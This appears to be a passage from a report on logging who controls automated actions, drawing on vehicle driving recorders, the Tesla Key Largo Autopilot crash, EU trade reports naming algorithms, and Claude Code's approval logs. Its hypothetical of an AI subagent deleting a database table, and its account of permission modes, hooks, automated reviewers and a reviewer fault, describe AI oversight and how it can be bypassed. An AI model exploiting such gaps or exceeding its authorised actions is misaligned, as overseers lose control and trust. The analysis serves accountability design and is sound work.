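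In practice, people will use the record to determine liability. Chen and Hynd (2025), in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, advised the British government on what a DSSAD should store. In their example, the record confirms that the automation was in control at the time of an incident, so the manufacturer, not the person on board, is legally liable. In Great Britain the liable party would be the "authorised self-driving entity", the company that answers for the vehicle's automated driving.

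Lena's crash is the easy case. She was in control at the moment of impact, but a rule based on the last DSSAD entry would hold her responsible after she had been driving for two seconds at most, in a situation the car had brought her into. The record can establish that she took over and roughly when. How much time a driver should get before becoming responsible is a legal question, and better time stamps would only show whether Lena had had that long.

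### Driverless vehicles

On 24 June 2026 WP.29 approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. One of them, UN Regulation 185, covers everything from cars to buses and heavy trucks. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the regulation on 30 July, and it will take effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties to the underlying treaty object.

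Regulation 185 relies less on pass-or-fail tests than older vehicle rules do. According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), it puts more weight on the manufacturer's safety management, its documented argument that the vehicle is safe, and monitoring once vehicles are on the road. This makes the recorder more important, because regulators have to check the manufacturer's argument against what the vehicles do.

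The recording rules are in Annex 8. According to a report on GlobalAutoRegs, GRVA heard in January 2026 that the annex had taken over guidance that governments had drawn up separately. The summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* describes two kinds of record. One is a list of time-stamped events, like the list in Regulation 157, that includes the automation turning on and off, its fallback responses, and the vehicle leaving the conditions the automation was designed for. The other is a continuous record of the vehicle's motion and sensor information around a trigger such as a collision.

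In the spring of 2026 the expert group on recorders agreed to add images to the draft. According to GlobalAutoRegs, images would be mandatory from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after it. Because a vehicle can't predict a crash seven seconds ahead, it has to keep overwriting a short stretch of images and save them only when a trigger fires.

For Lena's crash, the images would begin at 08:31:06, one second before the transition demand. If they showed the road ahead, an investigator could see the roadworks the automation had to deal with, and the measurements of the car's motion would show which way she swerved. If the transition demand had come ten seconds before the impact instead of six, the images would have started too late to include it, and only the event entry would show that the car had issued it. Images of the road would not show what the automation displayed to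 Lena, whereas the images BEA wanted after flight 447 would have shown the instruments in front of the pilots.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a draft guide to these rules, would let people use the vehicle's own display to look up when the automation turned on and off, with data protection limits on access to the exact times. It also allows manufacturers to store the data outside the vehicle, as long as others can retrieve it through a publicly available standard. Storing the data elsewhere protects it from the crash, but may well leave it on servers owned by the company whose automation is under investigation.

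Vehicles under Regulation 157 may continue to keep the less detailed record for some time. At the January session, Sweden asked whether there were plans to bring the regulation's recording rules into line with newer ones.

### The argument over storage

CLEPA, the European association of car parts suppliers, welcomed the new rules but had reservations about the recorder. In its statement, *Shaping the standard*, it warns that requiring "excessive or non-essential" data would raise cloud storage costs, complicate vehicle designs and slow compliance. CLEPA gives no figures and doesn't name the data it considers non-essential.

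In May 2026, it and OICA, the international carmakers' organisation, had made a more specific case about the triggers for heavy vehicles, which GlobalAutoRegs' *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026) summarises. The crash recorders in trucks and buses start recording on signals such as sudden deceleration or the vehicle's last stop. The two associations call these unreliable signs of a crash, and consider sudden deceleration too sensitive a trigger for detailed measurements that a vehicle has to store for months. This is a good objection, for a stronger reason than cost. If a truck saves a detailed recording every time it brakes hard, and its memory replaces the oldest data first, a few weeks of heavy traffic could erase the recording of a real collision.

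The associations would rather use detected collisions as the trigger, with the airbag system either serving as an optional extra trigger or being replaced by a new independent one. Chen and Hynd's comparison with older crash recorders shows the weakness of airbag triggers. Those recorders typically store data only when an impact is severe enough to deploy the airbags, so hitting a pedestrian or cyclist may leave no recording. Such an impact would also barely register on a forty-tonne truck. Without an airbag trigger, recording depends on the automation detecting that it has hit someone. A failure to detect this is among the faults an investigator would most want to find, but it could also prevent the recording. An independent trigger would help if it doesn't rely on the same sensors and software.

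Chen and Hynd argue for fuller data because they want to compare what the automation did with what its maker claimed it would do. Event entries can show that the car began a minimum risk manoeuvre, but not whether it carried out the manoeuvre sensibly. They are still selective about what to keep. They started from the data already available in automated vehicles, asked collision investigators to separate the essential items from the merely useful, and specified each priority item with the burden on manufacturers in mind. They also wrote out plausible incidents to show what each item would contribute. CLEPA could use the same method to identify data that no investigation needs.

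Recording who was in control takes very little storage. Even at a generous 100 bytes per entry, the 2,500 entries in the footnote to Regulation 157 would take up 250 kilobytes, far less than a photograph from a modern phone. Images and continuous measurements take up most of the memory. A manufacturer could delete those after a few months and keep the list of handovers for the life of the car.

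## A Tesla crash in which driver and Autopilot were both acting

Under Regulation 157, either the car or the driver is driving, with at most a few seconds of overlap at a handover. With driver assistance, both can be driving at once for minutes at a time. In 2019, Tesla's Autopilot combined cruise control, which managed the speed, with Autosteer, which kept the car in its lane. The driver could press the accelerator to go faster while the car kept steering.

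George McGee and Autopilot were both controlling his Tesla Model S when it ran through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, on the evening of 25 April 2019. McGee had dropped his phone and was reaching for it. The car was going about 62 mph (100 km/h) when it hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing next to it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, was killed, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly injured. McGee settled with Angulo and the Benavides family, who also sued Tesla. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned a third of the fault to Tesla.

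### Who controlled what

The table draws on the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025), in which Judge Beth Bloom set out the facts both sides agreed on. The entry for the last 20 seconds comes from Tesla's (2025) motion asking her to set the verdict aside.

| Time before impact | McGee | The car |
|---|---|---|
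| Earlier in the drive | Switches Autopilot on | Steers and keeps to 45 mph or less |
| About 72 seconds | Presses the accelerator | Keeps steering, but no longer limits the speed |
| 66.1 seconds | Keeps pressing | Displays a message that cruise control will not brake |
| Last 20 seconds | Holds the wheel and presses the accelerator | Detects his grip and keeps steering |
| 1.65 seconds | Has not braked | Autopilot aborts with a visual alert and gives no cause |
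| Impact | Has not braked | Has given no collision warning and has not used its emergency brakes |

The 72-second figure is calculated from the fact that the message about braking appears after the driver has overridden cruise control for six seconds. The table doesn't show when McGee looked down, which is known only from what he said afterwards. The car checked his attention by measuring the force on the steering wheel, so it registered a hand on the wheel while he was looking at the floor.

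A log with one field for who was driving would be wrong whichever value it held. "Human" would omit that the car steered until the last two seconds, while "automation" would omit that McGee chose the speed and that his foot had stopped cruise control from braking. Neither value fits the final 1.65 seconds well, in which the car covered about 150 feet (46 metres), because Autopilot had stopped steering and McGee wasn't looking.

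In its motion, Tesla nevertheless described the final moments as under human control: "McGee was driving the car; the car wasn't driving itself." But according to the agreed facts in Bloom's order, "the car continued to steer while Mr. McGee pushed the accelerator pedal". The difference also affected the evidence. Tesla's expert ran crash tests with driver assistance switched off, on the grounds that McGee had overridden it. The plaintiffs objected that the car had not been in that state. Bloom let the jury hear about the tests because the two sides disputed which features had still been working.

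A more useful record would have separate entries for who controlled steering, speed and braking at the time, and should also say how strongly the person intervened. McGee never pressed the accelerator more than 20 percent of the way down, and both sides agreed that Autopilot stays engaged at that level. In a later fatal crash in Texas, a Model 3 driver pressed the pedal all the way down, and investigators concluded from this that he "overrode" Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Marquette University Law School's *Yet Another Fatal "Autopilot" Crash* (2026) argues that flooring the pedal is "active human control" and not passive supervision. That is a fair reading of the Texas crash, but a log entry of "override" would also cover McGee's lighter press. Regulation 157's list of override events has the same limitation because it gives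 the type of input but not its size.

People can share control with software agents too. Suppose Ana had raised a limit on how many tables the subagent could delete per hour, while the subagent kept choosing which ones to delete. They would have shared control of the deletions, much as McGee controlled the car's speed while Autopilot steered.

Braking was the hardest function to reconstruct. McGee's foot might have disabled the emergency brakes, Autopilot might have suppressed them, or they might have been working normally but not designed for this kind of obstacle. In each case the log would show only that the car did not brake. Mary Cummings, an expert for the plaintiffs, could not tell whether Autopilot had suppressed the brakes or they had failed independently.

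The car had detected the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but Tesla says the detection came from a "shadow mode", which collected data for developing future features and could neither brake nor steer. A log of detections therefore has to record which program made each one and whether that program could act on it. A company might likewise test a new safety checker by running it in the background. If the checker had flagged Ana's deletion, an investigator would need to know that it could not block anything.

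The warnings are also in dispute. According to the agreed facts, McGee received no further alerts between the message about braking and the crash, although the same order mentions a visual alert when Autopilot aborted. In its motion, Tesla counts one audible and four visual warnings in the last 75 seconds. The two accounts are mostly compatible if the audible warning and two of the visual ones came in the nine seconds before the message about braking. But a jury would get a very different impression from "four visual warnings in 75 seconds" than from "no warning for the next minute".

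### The missing crash data

After a crash, a Tesla's Autopilot computer packs camera images and other data into a file called a snapshot and sends it to the company. Tesla can turn the snapshot into a video marked with what the software detected. According to *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, by the Washington Post reporters Thadani and Siddiqui, McGee's car uploaded its snapshot right after the crash, Tesla's servers confirmed receipt, and the car then marked its own copy for deletion, which is standard practice.

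The Florida Highway Patrol had the car's computers. About two months after the crash, its investigator, David Riso, took them to a Tesla service centre for help reading them. A technician copied some data to a thumb drive and told him it was corrupted. The technician later attested that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, which held the snapshot. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it. Switching on the computer can start software updates, which could overwrite a file marked for deletion.

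The plaintiffs asked Tesla for the crash data in May 2023. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), Tesla said it had found video from the forward camera and a diagnostic log, but no snapshot. It had searched by the identification numbers of the computer and the trip, and concluded that the car had never sent one. In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the computers from the Highway Patrol. Both sides inspected them that October, and Tesla extracted more log data but still didn't produce the snapshot.

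The plaintiffs' experts then recovered all of it with help from a hacker known online as greentheonly, who had experience extracting data from damaged Teslas. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, he opposed Tesla's proposal to switch on the Autopilot computer and see what it held. He worked instead from an exact copy of its contents, and within minutes found the data marked for deletion and the confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot.

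Tesla then admitted that the data had been on its servers all along. It called its failure to find the data a reasonable mistake or, at worst, a negligent oversight, and its lawyer Joel Smith told the Post that the company had been "clumsy". The plaintiffs accused Tesla of deliberately hiding the data and trying to destroy it. A manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in the central database. It is unclear how this testimony fits with Tesla's admission. The deletion may have removed only some of the files or an index entry.

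In April 2025 Bloom found that Tesla had been negligent, but was not persuaded that it had withheld or destroyed anything on purpose. She refused to decide the case against the company as a punishment, but ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering and evaluating the data.

Even if the whole affair was an accident, it shows the problem with letting a system's maker keep its log. Tesla had the only copy that anyone could easily read. Its staff ran the search, and its lawyers told the court what the search had found. An outsider can examine a record for tampering, and some technical measures make tampering detectable, but neither helps when the holder says no record exists. The plaintiffs could disprove Tesla's claim only because the police had kept the wrecked car's computers for five years and someone outside Tesla could read them. Greentheonly told the Post that he couldn't do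 the same for a crash today, because Tesla has tightened access.

If an outside vendor stores the logs of Ana's agents, her company could cheaply protect itself by keeping a receipt for each log, much like the confirmation left in the car. The receipt would include the log's identifier and the time the vendor received it. The vendor could still lose a log, but it couldn't plausibly deny that the log had existed. Keeping a second copy of each log would be even better, but it would mean storing more private data.

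When the snapshot finally came out, both sides said it helped them. The video showed the car detecting a vehicle from about 170 feet away and a pedestrian from about 116 feet, or roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact at a steady 62 mph. Smith told the jury the video proved that an attentive driver would have had time to react. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, said it showed the car failing to warn McGee that the road was ending.

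### The driver's duty and Tesla's design

Tesla argued that McGee alone caused the crash. Autopilot was a "Level 2" system in the industry's classification, which means that the driver remains responsible throughout. McGee knew this, and knew that the car wouldn't stop at stop signs. He also knew the road, and acknowledged that he could have seen the junction clearly from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at his speed, if he had been watching. Tesla also argued that no car on sale in 2019 would have stopped in those conditions with the driver's foot on the accelerator. Emergency braking at the time was meant for the rear of a vehicle in the same lane, and extending it to objects outside the lane would have made cars brake for hazards that weren't there. The company warned that if manufacturers had to pay whenever a reckless driver overrode a safety feature, they would offer fewer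 such features.

The plaintiffs accepted that McGee had been negligent, but argued that Tesla should have foreseen such negligence and designed for it. The owner's manual said that Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads. The car could detect what kind of road it was on, yet Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on this one, which had cross traffic and pedestrians. Cadillac already restricted its comparable system to suitable roads, although Tesla replied that Cadillac's system was a different product because it was hands-free.

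The plaintiffs' best evidence may have come from Tesla's records. In three months, McGee had 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot shut itself off for the rest of the drive because he kept ignoring its warnings. He often got round this by pulling over, shifting into park and setting off again, and on average he had Autopilot back within two and a half minutes. He'd had one strikeout earlier on the day of the crash. Alan Moore, the plaintiffs' other expert, argued that a one-week suspension would have prevented the crash, and Tesla has since introduced one. But Moore conceded that McGee could have been distracted and crashed without Autopilot.

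The plaintiffs also blamed Tesla's marketing. Tesla had stated in a video that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons", and its chief executive, Elon Musk, had repeatedly praised Autopilot's abilities. McGee testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, later concluded that the name "Autopilot" might lead drivers to trust the system too much. But there was no evidence that McGee had seen the video or heard Musk's statements, and he didn't think Musk had influenced his purchase. Tesla said that many of the statements were about future cars, and that Musk had cautioned that Autopilot did not account for stop signs.

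Much of the disagreement is about how far back to look. The last 75 seconds favour Tesla, since McGee was speeding, had been warned and wasn't watching, but the plaintiffs can point to the previous three months, when Tesla's logs showed him repeatedly misusing the system and getting it back within minutes. Ana's case similarly depends on whether one looks at the afternoon of the deletion or at the day three months earlier when Ben wrote his rule.

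The jury found for the plaintiffs on 1 August 2025 (Hanson Bridgett, *Tesla’s “Nuclear” Verdict*, 2025). It assigned 67 percent of the responsibility to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla (Marquette University Law School, 2025). Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* puts Tesla's share of the compensation at $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, with another $200 million in punitive damages. The percentages divide fault and do not measure who was controlling the car. Tesla says it is impossible to tell which of the plaintiffs' theories the jury accepted.

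Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). By July the case was before a federal appeals court. The Chinese outlet 快科技 reported in *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026) that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia had asked the court to throw out the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation.

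Tesla asked Bloom for a new trial partly because she had let the plaintiffs argue in closing that the handling of the snapshot showed "consciousness of guilt". The plaintiffs could not have made that argument if the snapshot had turned up in the first search.

### Switching off just before impact

Checking Autopilot's status only at the moment McGee's car hit the Tahoe would have shown that it was off. NHTSA found the same pattern in 16 crashes in which Teslas hit emergency vehicles or trucks with warning signs. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than a second before impact, according to Fortune (2022). The Drive's *Tesla Autopilot Crashed Much More Than Other Driver-Assist Systems* reports that this happened in at least 16 separate instances, but the figure is an average, so the gap could have been longer in some of the crashes.

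A driving system may switch off because it has reached a situation it can't handle, and such situations often come just before a crash. The finding therefore doesn't show that Tesla designed Autopilot to switch off to shift blame to the driver. But whatever the reason, a count based on who was in control at the moment of impact would record these as crashes with a human driving, although no one can do much with a car in under a second.

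NHTSA's crash-reporting order avoids this by covering a longer period before the crash. According to NHTSA's 2022 summary, a company had to report a crash if a Level 2 system had been in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it and the crash was serious enough or involved someone such as a pedestrian. By mid-May 2022 the agency had received reports of 392 such crashes. At 62 mph, a car travels about half a mile in 30 seconds, so the window covers both a shutdown just before the crash and the approach to the hazard, when an attentive driver might still have prevented the crash.

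The window also includes some crashes in which the automation played no part. A driver might take over calmly, drive for 25 seconds and then hit something. A crash's inclusion on the list means only that investigators should look at its timeline.

NHTSA's closing report on its Autopilot investigation found that in 59 of 109 crashes, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds before the crash. In a set of 135 crashes, 82 percent of drivers either didn't brake or braked less than a second before the crash, even though they were supposed to be supervising the car. Tesla could cite these figures as evidence that the drivers were careless, while the plaintiffs could argue that Autopilot made them so.

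For software agents, 30 seconds could be far too short. If the subagent had scheduled the deletion for midnight and then handed the job back to Ana at five o'clock, no agent would have been running when the table disappeared. A reporting rule for agents would work better if it traced the command back to whoever issued it, however long ago.

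## Securities trading: naming the person or the algorithm behind a trade

When an investment firm in the EU buys or sells shares, it has to report each trade to its national regulator by the end of the next trading day. In the report, the firm identifies the person or algorithm that decided on the trade and, separately, the person or algorithm that decided how to carry it out. The regulator therefore usually has this information before anyone suspects a problem, whereas experts had to work out from raw data who had been controlling what after McGee's crash.

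The rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2016), which has applied since January 2018. They are meant to help regulators detect market abuse, such as trading on inside information. According to the regulation's introduction, the "persons or computer algorithms" that make trading decisions may be responsible for the abuse. For an algorithm, "responsible" can only mean that it produced the trade, since an algorithm cannot be fined. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the national regulators, publishes guidance on filling in the reports.

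### The two fields

Field 57 is for the investment decision, which is the choice to buy or sell that particular instrument. Field 59 is for execution, which covers choosing the trading venue, the firm to send the order to and any other conditions for carrying out the order. Execution here involves decisions, whereas the database server made none when it deleted Ana's table. The exchange is the closest equivalent to that server in a share trade, and it has its own field.

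Field 57 applies only when the firm trades for itself or manages a client's money under a discretionary mandate, the client's standing approval for the firm to choose investments. If the client picks the shares, the firm leaves field 57 empty and identifies the client elsewhere in the report. The report also has fields for an outsider who decides on the client's behalf.

Field 59 should never be empty. According to ESMA's guidelines, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Block 5* (2016), the firm enters "NORE" if the client or someone else outside the firm decided how to carry out the trade. An investigator can therefore tell a trade in which nobody at the firm made that decision from one in which somebody forgot to fill in the field. Field 57 has no such default value, so an investigator who finds it blank has to check other fields to see whether it should be empty.

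When one firm passes an order to another and the second firm agrees to report the trade, the first must send it the code for whoever made the investment decision. The second firm then enters that code in field 57.

### Codes that stay the same

A person's code consists of a country code and usually a national identification number. For some people, the firm instead builds the second part from the date of birth and the first five letters of each name. For example, the second part for a hypothetical trader named Marta Lind, born on 4 May 1988, would be 19880504MARTALIND#, where the # pads her four-letter surname to five characters. ESMA expects firms in different countries to arrive at the same code for the same person.

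Some firms objected that national laws prevented them from disclosing personal data. ESMA replied in *Guidelines on transaction reporting, order record keeping and clock synchronisation* (2016), a report on the responses to its consultation, that the underlying EU legislation requires firms to identify the decision-maker. ESMA also wants to compare field 57 with the buyer and seller fields to detect abuses such as front running, in which someone trades for themselves just before a client's large order moves the price. Suppose Marta buys shares for herself through an outside broker, and an hour later buys a large number of the same shares for a client. She is the buyer in the first report and the decision-maker in the second. If both firms use the same code for her, a regulator can connect the two reports with a simple search.

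For algorithms, each firm assigns its own codes, of up to 50 characters. Article 8 of the regulation sets three conditions:

- Each set of code or trading strategy that makes up an algorithm has its own identifier, whatever instruments or markets the algorithm trades in.
- The firm uses that identifier consistently for the algorithm, or for that version of it.
- The identifier is unique over time, so the firm can't give a retired algorithm's identifier to a new one.

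A regulator can use these identifiers to collect years of trades by one algorithm and look for patterns that no single trade would show. This is hard to do across firms, because Article 8 doesn't require two firms that buy the same algorithm from a vendor to give it the same identifier.

Article 8 also doesn't specify how much an algorithm has to change before it needs a new identifier. This would be a bigger problem with AI agents. The subagent that deleted Ana's table could behave quite differently if its model, standing instructions or tools changed, even if the program that runs it stayed the same. An identifier for an agent would need to cover all of these, or an investigator might treat two very different systems as one.

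### Three trades

Suppose Marta's firm trades with its own money and has two algorithms. R12 only carries out orders, while S7 can also decide what to buy.

| Trade | Field 57: investment decision | Field 59: execution | What the fields omit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta decides to buy 50,000 shares and gives the order to R12, which chooses the venues | Marta | R12 | Any instructions Marta gave R12 |
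| S7 decides to buy the shares and chooses the venue | S7 | S7 | Who switched S7 on, set its limits or was watching it |
| S7 decides to buy the shares and chooses venue A, but Marta redirects the order to venue B | S7 | Marta or S7, depending on the firm's criteria | The override, and S7's original choice |

The two fields suit the first trade best. A log with one field for the user would probably give only Marta's name, and an investigator might blame her for choosing a venue she had never considered. But if Marta told R12 to finish by noon, she also had a part in the execution. The firm would probably still enter R12 for the execution, and the report would omit the deadline, which could explain why R12 bought so fast at a poor price.

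In the second trade, the firm reports that no person made either decision, so the report contains less about supervision than it would for a human trader. When a person makes the investment decision, field 58 gives the country of the branch that supervises that person, and field 60 does the same for execution. Neither field applies to an algorithm, so an investigator has to ask the firm who was supposed to be supervising S7.

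In the third trade, the report lists venue B as the place of the trade and has no field for venue A. If the firm enters Marta in field 59, she appears to have handled the whole execution, although S7 may have chosen the timing and size of the order. If the firm enters S7, the report looks the same as if S7 had chosen venue B itself. If the price at venue B turned out to be suspicious, an investigator would first want to know about the override. The recorder in an automated car has to store the driver's takeover as a separate event, but a transaction report records only the outcome.

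### Criteria set in advance

When several people or algorithms take part in executing a trade, Article 9 requires the firm to identify the one with primary responsibility, using criteria it has set beforehand. The regulation's introduction adds that the firm should do this "on a consistent basis".

Setting the criteria in advance makes it harder for a firm to shift blame later. If its rule is to name whoever made the final choice of venue, it has to name Marta rather than S7 for the third trade, whether the trade made money or broke the law. A regulator can also ask for the criteria and check whether the firm followed them.

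However, the firm writes those criteria, and the regulation doesn't specify what they should contain. One firm could name the algorithm whenever one took any part in the execution, so its traders would rarely appear in field 59. Another firm could do the opposite. If a regulator used field 59 to compare how much of each firm's trading was automated, the result would partly reflect the firms' different criteria. The report has no field for the criterion the firm applied, so the regulator couldn't correct for this without asking each firm.

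Article 8, the rule for investment decisions, requires criteria when more than one person takes the decision. It also leaves a gap, because it doesn't mention decisions shared by a person and an algorithm. Suppose S7 proposes 300 purchases a day and Marta clicks "yes" to nearly all of them. Entering Marta in field 57 makes it look as if she thought of the trades herself, while entering S7 hides the fact that a person could have refused them.

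Many companies now use AI agents in this way. A record that names only the agent or only the approver is incomplete, whatever criteria are used to choose between them, so the approval needs its own entry.

One name may be enough for market surveillance. ESMA counted around 14.65 billion records from banks and investment firms under the EU's three main reporting regimes (*Final Report On the Call for Evidence*, 2026). With that many records, a regulator mainly needs a name to search by and ask about first. It can get the details from the firm later, but only if the firm has kept a fuller record.

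If Ana's company had used these two fields, it would have entered the subagent in both, because the subagent chose the table and the command that deleted it. This would have been much better than the log line with Ana's name, but Ben's rule and Ana's request would still be missing.

### Who can check the answers

The regulator receives every report, so the firm doesn't hold the only copy and can't credibly deny having filed one. Tesla, by contrast, could mistakenly tell a court that McGee's car had never sent its crash data. If a report is corrected or cancelled through an outside reporting service, the investment firm must keep the details of the change.

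Firms also have to test their reporting and regularly compare their trading records with samples of reports that the regulator sends them. If the regulator sends no samples, they compare the records with the reports they filed. When they find an error, they must promptly tell the regulator. These checks should catch a mistyped code, but if the firm's trading system also wrongly names Marta as the decision-maker, they won't show that it was S7.

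The firm on the other side of the trade cannot help much either. Under separate EU rules for derivatives, both parties generally report the same contract, and ESMA values the two independent reports because regulators can check them for mismatches. The other party may be able to confirm the price and quantity of Marta's trade, but it cannot know whether she or an algorithm decided on it. Unless the regulator investigates, it has to rely on Marta's firm for that information.

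A company that runs AI agents could improve its records a little by having separate programs record separate facts. The agent would log which action it chose, while the program that controls approvals would log which actions it allowed and under which rule. An investigator could then compare the two logs, though both would still belong to the same company.

### The rules in 2026

Fields 57 and 59 are still in force. ESMA consulted on amending the regulation but decided in June 2025 to propose no changes, according to regalert.today's *Final Report on RTS 22 on transaction data reporting* (2025). It concluded that the burden on firms came from having several separate reporting regimes, and started a review of all of them.

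That review ended in July 2026 and recommended that firms report each trade only once, under a single framework. ESMA expects the new system to be ready in the second half of 2031 if EU lawmakers make the necessary changes by mid-2028. It has not yet decided which fields the new reports will contain, so fields 57 and 59 could be kept, changed or dropped.

Some signs suggest that ESMA wants to keep the information. In the meantime, it plans to ask national regulators to pay less attention to certain optional fields that they don't use or whose contents they can get elsewhere. The list includes the marker for short sales, but neither field 57 nor field 59. Their absence is weak evidence, since the list covers only optional fields. There is stronger evidence in ESMA's insistence that letting one financial firm report for both sides of a trade must not affect the duty to provide personal information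 where the rules require it. Firms told ESMA that exchanging such information with each other would raise serious legal and data protection concerns.

Many in the industry would prefer that only one side of a trade report it. ESMA rejected this for derivatives and securities financing because regulators would lose the second, independent report, but Wilkes (2026), in *Lifeline keeps Europe’s hopes afloat for single-sided reporting*, writes that the industry may still get the change. If lawmakers extended single-sided reporting to share trades, they would have to decide how regulators would learn who had made the decision at the firm that no longer reported. Changes to Britain's version of the transaction-reporting rules take effect on 3 April 2028, according to Asset Servicing Times' *FCA introduces new MiFIR rules to cut reporting costs by £100m*.

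A firm that finds a mistake in its reports, such as a wrong code, currently has to correct the previous five years of them in normal cases. In the nearer term, ESMA plans to cut this to three years, although regulators could still ask for up to five in serious cases. Suppose Marta's firm discovers that for four years it has been using S7's identifier for a second, unrelated strategy. Under the new default, it would correct the last three years of reports, and the oldest year's reports would still mix the two strategies unless a regulator asked for more. Firms would still have to keep their own records for five years, so an investigator could separate the trades by hand.

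## Coding agents: how approval decisions are logged

If Marta clicks "yes" on a purchase that S7 proposed, the trade report has no place to record the click. Coding agents can record this kind of approval. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can each log every decision to allow or refuse a tool call, along with where the decision came from. These entries are clearest when a person has just answered a question, and much less clear for standing approvals such as Ben's rule.

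### The decision entry in Claude Code

Claude Code exports its log in OpenTelemetry, an open format that many monitoring products can read. The entry for an approval decision, "tool_decision", records the name of the tool, whether the decision was "accept" or "reject", and which of six sources the decision came from. The table is based on Anthropic's documentation for the interactive version, which programmers use in a terminal.

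| Source | Decision | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| config | Accept or reject | A setting, a mode or an earlier grant decided, and Claude Code didn't ask anyone |
| hook | Accept or reject | A check that someone had attached to the approval step decided |
| user_permanent | Accept | The user chose "Yes, and don't ask again", which saves a rule in their personal settings |
| user_temporary | Accept | The user chose "Yes" once, or allowed file reading or editing for the rest of the session |
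| user_abort | Reject | The user dismissed the question without answering |
| user_reject | Reject | The user chose "No" |

Answering "No" and dismissing the question both stop the call, but only "No" shows that the person refused the command. Someone who dismisses the question may just want to reword the request.

A hook can be a short script that checks for forbidden words, or it can ask an AI model to judge the call. The log gives the source as "hook" in both cases. At the start of a session, Claude Code also lists each hook's type and the kind of settings it came from, so an investigator can narrow down what made the decision. An "accept" from a hook may also result from a malfunction. In October 2026, Anthropic fixed a fault that made some AI-judged hooks allow calls that their instructions said to block.

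The broadest value, "config", covers the project's settings, the user's own rules, company policy, options set when the program started, the current permission mode, permission granted earlier in the session, and tools that Claude Code treats as safe. According to Anthropic, the entry "doesn't indicate which of these sources matched".

The entry for Ana's deleted table would read "accept" and "config". Unlike the database log, it would show that Claude Code didn't prompt anyone to approve this deletion. But the entry would be the same whether the permission came from Ben's rule, one of Ana's own rules or an IT department policy.

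### Linking the request, the decision and the result

When Ana submits a request, Claude Code logs it with an identifier, "prompt.id", and puts the same identifier on every entry until the next request. Each tool call has its own identifier, "tool_use_id", which appears on both the decision and the result. An investigator can trace a deletion from its result to the decision that allowed it, and then to the request that led to it. A refused call has no result, so the decision entry is the main evidence that the agent tried to make the call.

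Claude Code makes a request entry, named "user_prompt", even when it starts a turn on its own, so the entry alone doesn't prove that a person typed anything. A turn is the work between a prompt and the point where the agent stops. Entry numbers restart when a user resumes an old session, so they don't always show the order of events. Anthropic advises sorting entries by time and using the numbers only to order those with the same timestamp.

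A separate entry, "permission_mode_changed", records a control transition. A permission mode determines which actions Claude Code asks about. In the default mode it asks about most actions that could change something, in "acceptEdits" it lets file edits through, in "auto" an automated reviewer takes over most of the questions, and in "bypassPermissions" it skips them. The entry gives the old mode, the new mode and usually a trigger:

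- "shift_tab" means that the user pressed the keyboard shortcut for switching modes.
- "exit_plan_mode" means that the session left the mode in which the agent only draws up a plan.
- "auto_opt_in" means that the user opted in to auto mode.
- "auto_gate_denied" means that a check refused auto mode.

The trigger is missing if another program changed the mode through Anthropic's software development kit (SDK) or the change came over a remote connection. An investigator has to know that a missing trigger means one of these two things. An explicit value, like ESMA's "NORE" code, would be clearer.

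The bigger gap is that a session can start in a permissive mode and stay there, leaving no mode change to log. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25 percent of interactive sessions start in bypass mode.

### Four approvals, two values

Suppose Ben uses Claude Code in a terminal to fix the company's invoicing program. The last two columns show fields that Anthropic added in October 2026.

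| Call | What happened | Source | Permission mode | Reviewer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Code asks to run a test, and Ben answers "Yes" | user_temporary | default | |
| 2 | It asks to read a file in a folder of old invoices, and Ben allows reading there for the rest of the session | user_temporary | default | |
| 3 | It reads another file in that folder without asking | config | default | |
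| 4 | After Ben switches to auto mode, the automated reviewer allows a command that moves the old invoices | config | auto | allow |

Calls 1 and 2 have the same source, although Ben's first answer covered one command and his second covered any number of later reads. Calls 3 and 4 also have the same source, although Ben had in effect approved call 3 a few minutes earlier and had never considered call 4.

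An investigator who wants to explain call 3 can look back through the session for a grant. The log has two "user_temporary" entries, and the source field doesn't show which one was lasting. If the company logs the details of each call, the matching folder makes call 2 the obvious candidate. But a rule in Ben's personal settings or a company policy could also have allowed the read. To rule those out, the investigator would need every settings file as it stood that afternoon. The shared project file probably has a version history, but Ben's personal file probably doesn't, and he may have edited it since.

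Products built on the SDK have the opposite problem. Their logs record a later call that matches a session grant as "user_temporary" again, and one that matches a saved personal rule as "user_permanent". Call 3 would look as if Ben had just clicked "Yes", even if he was away from his desk. According to Anthropic's documentation, the SDK's rules also apply to Cowork, an agent in its desktop app that works in folders the user connects. So if a company uses both products, the same kind of approval can appear as a setting in one log and as a person's answer in the other.

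### What the automated reviewer's verdict adds

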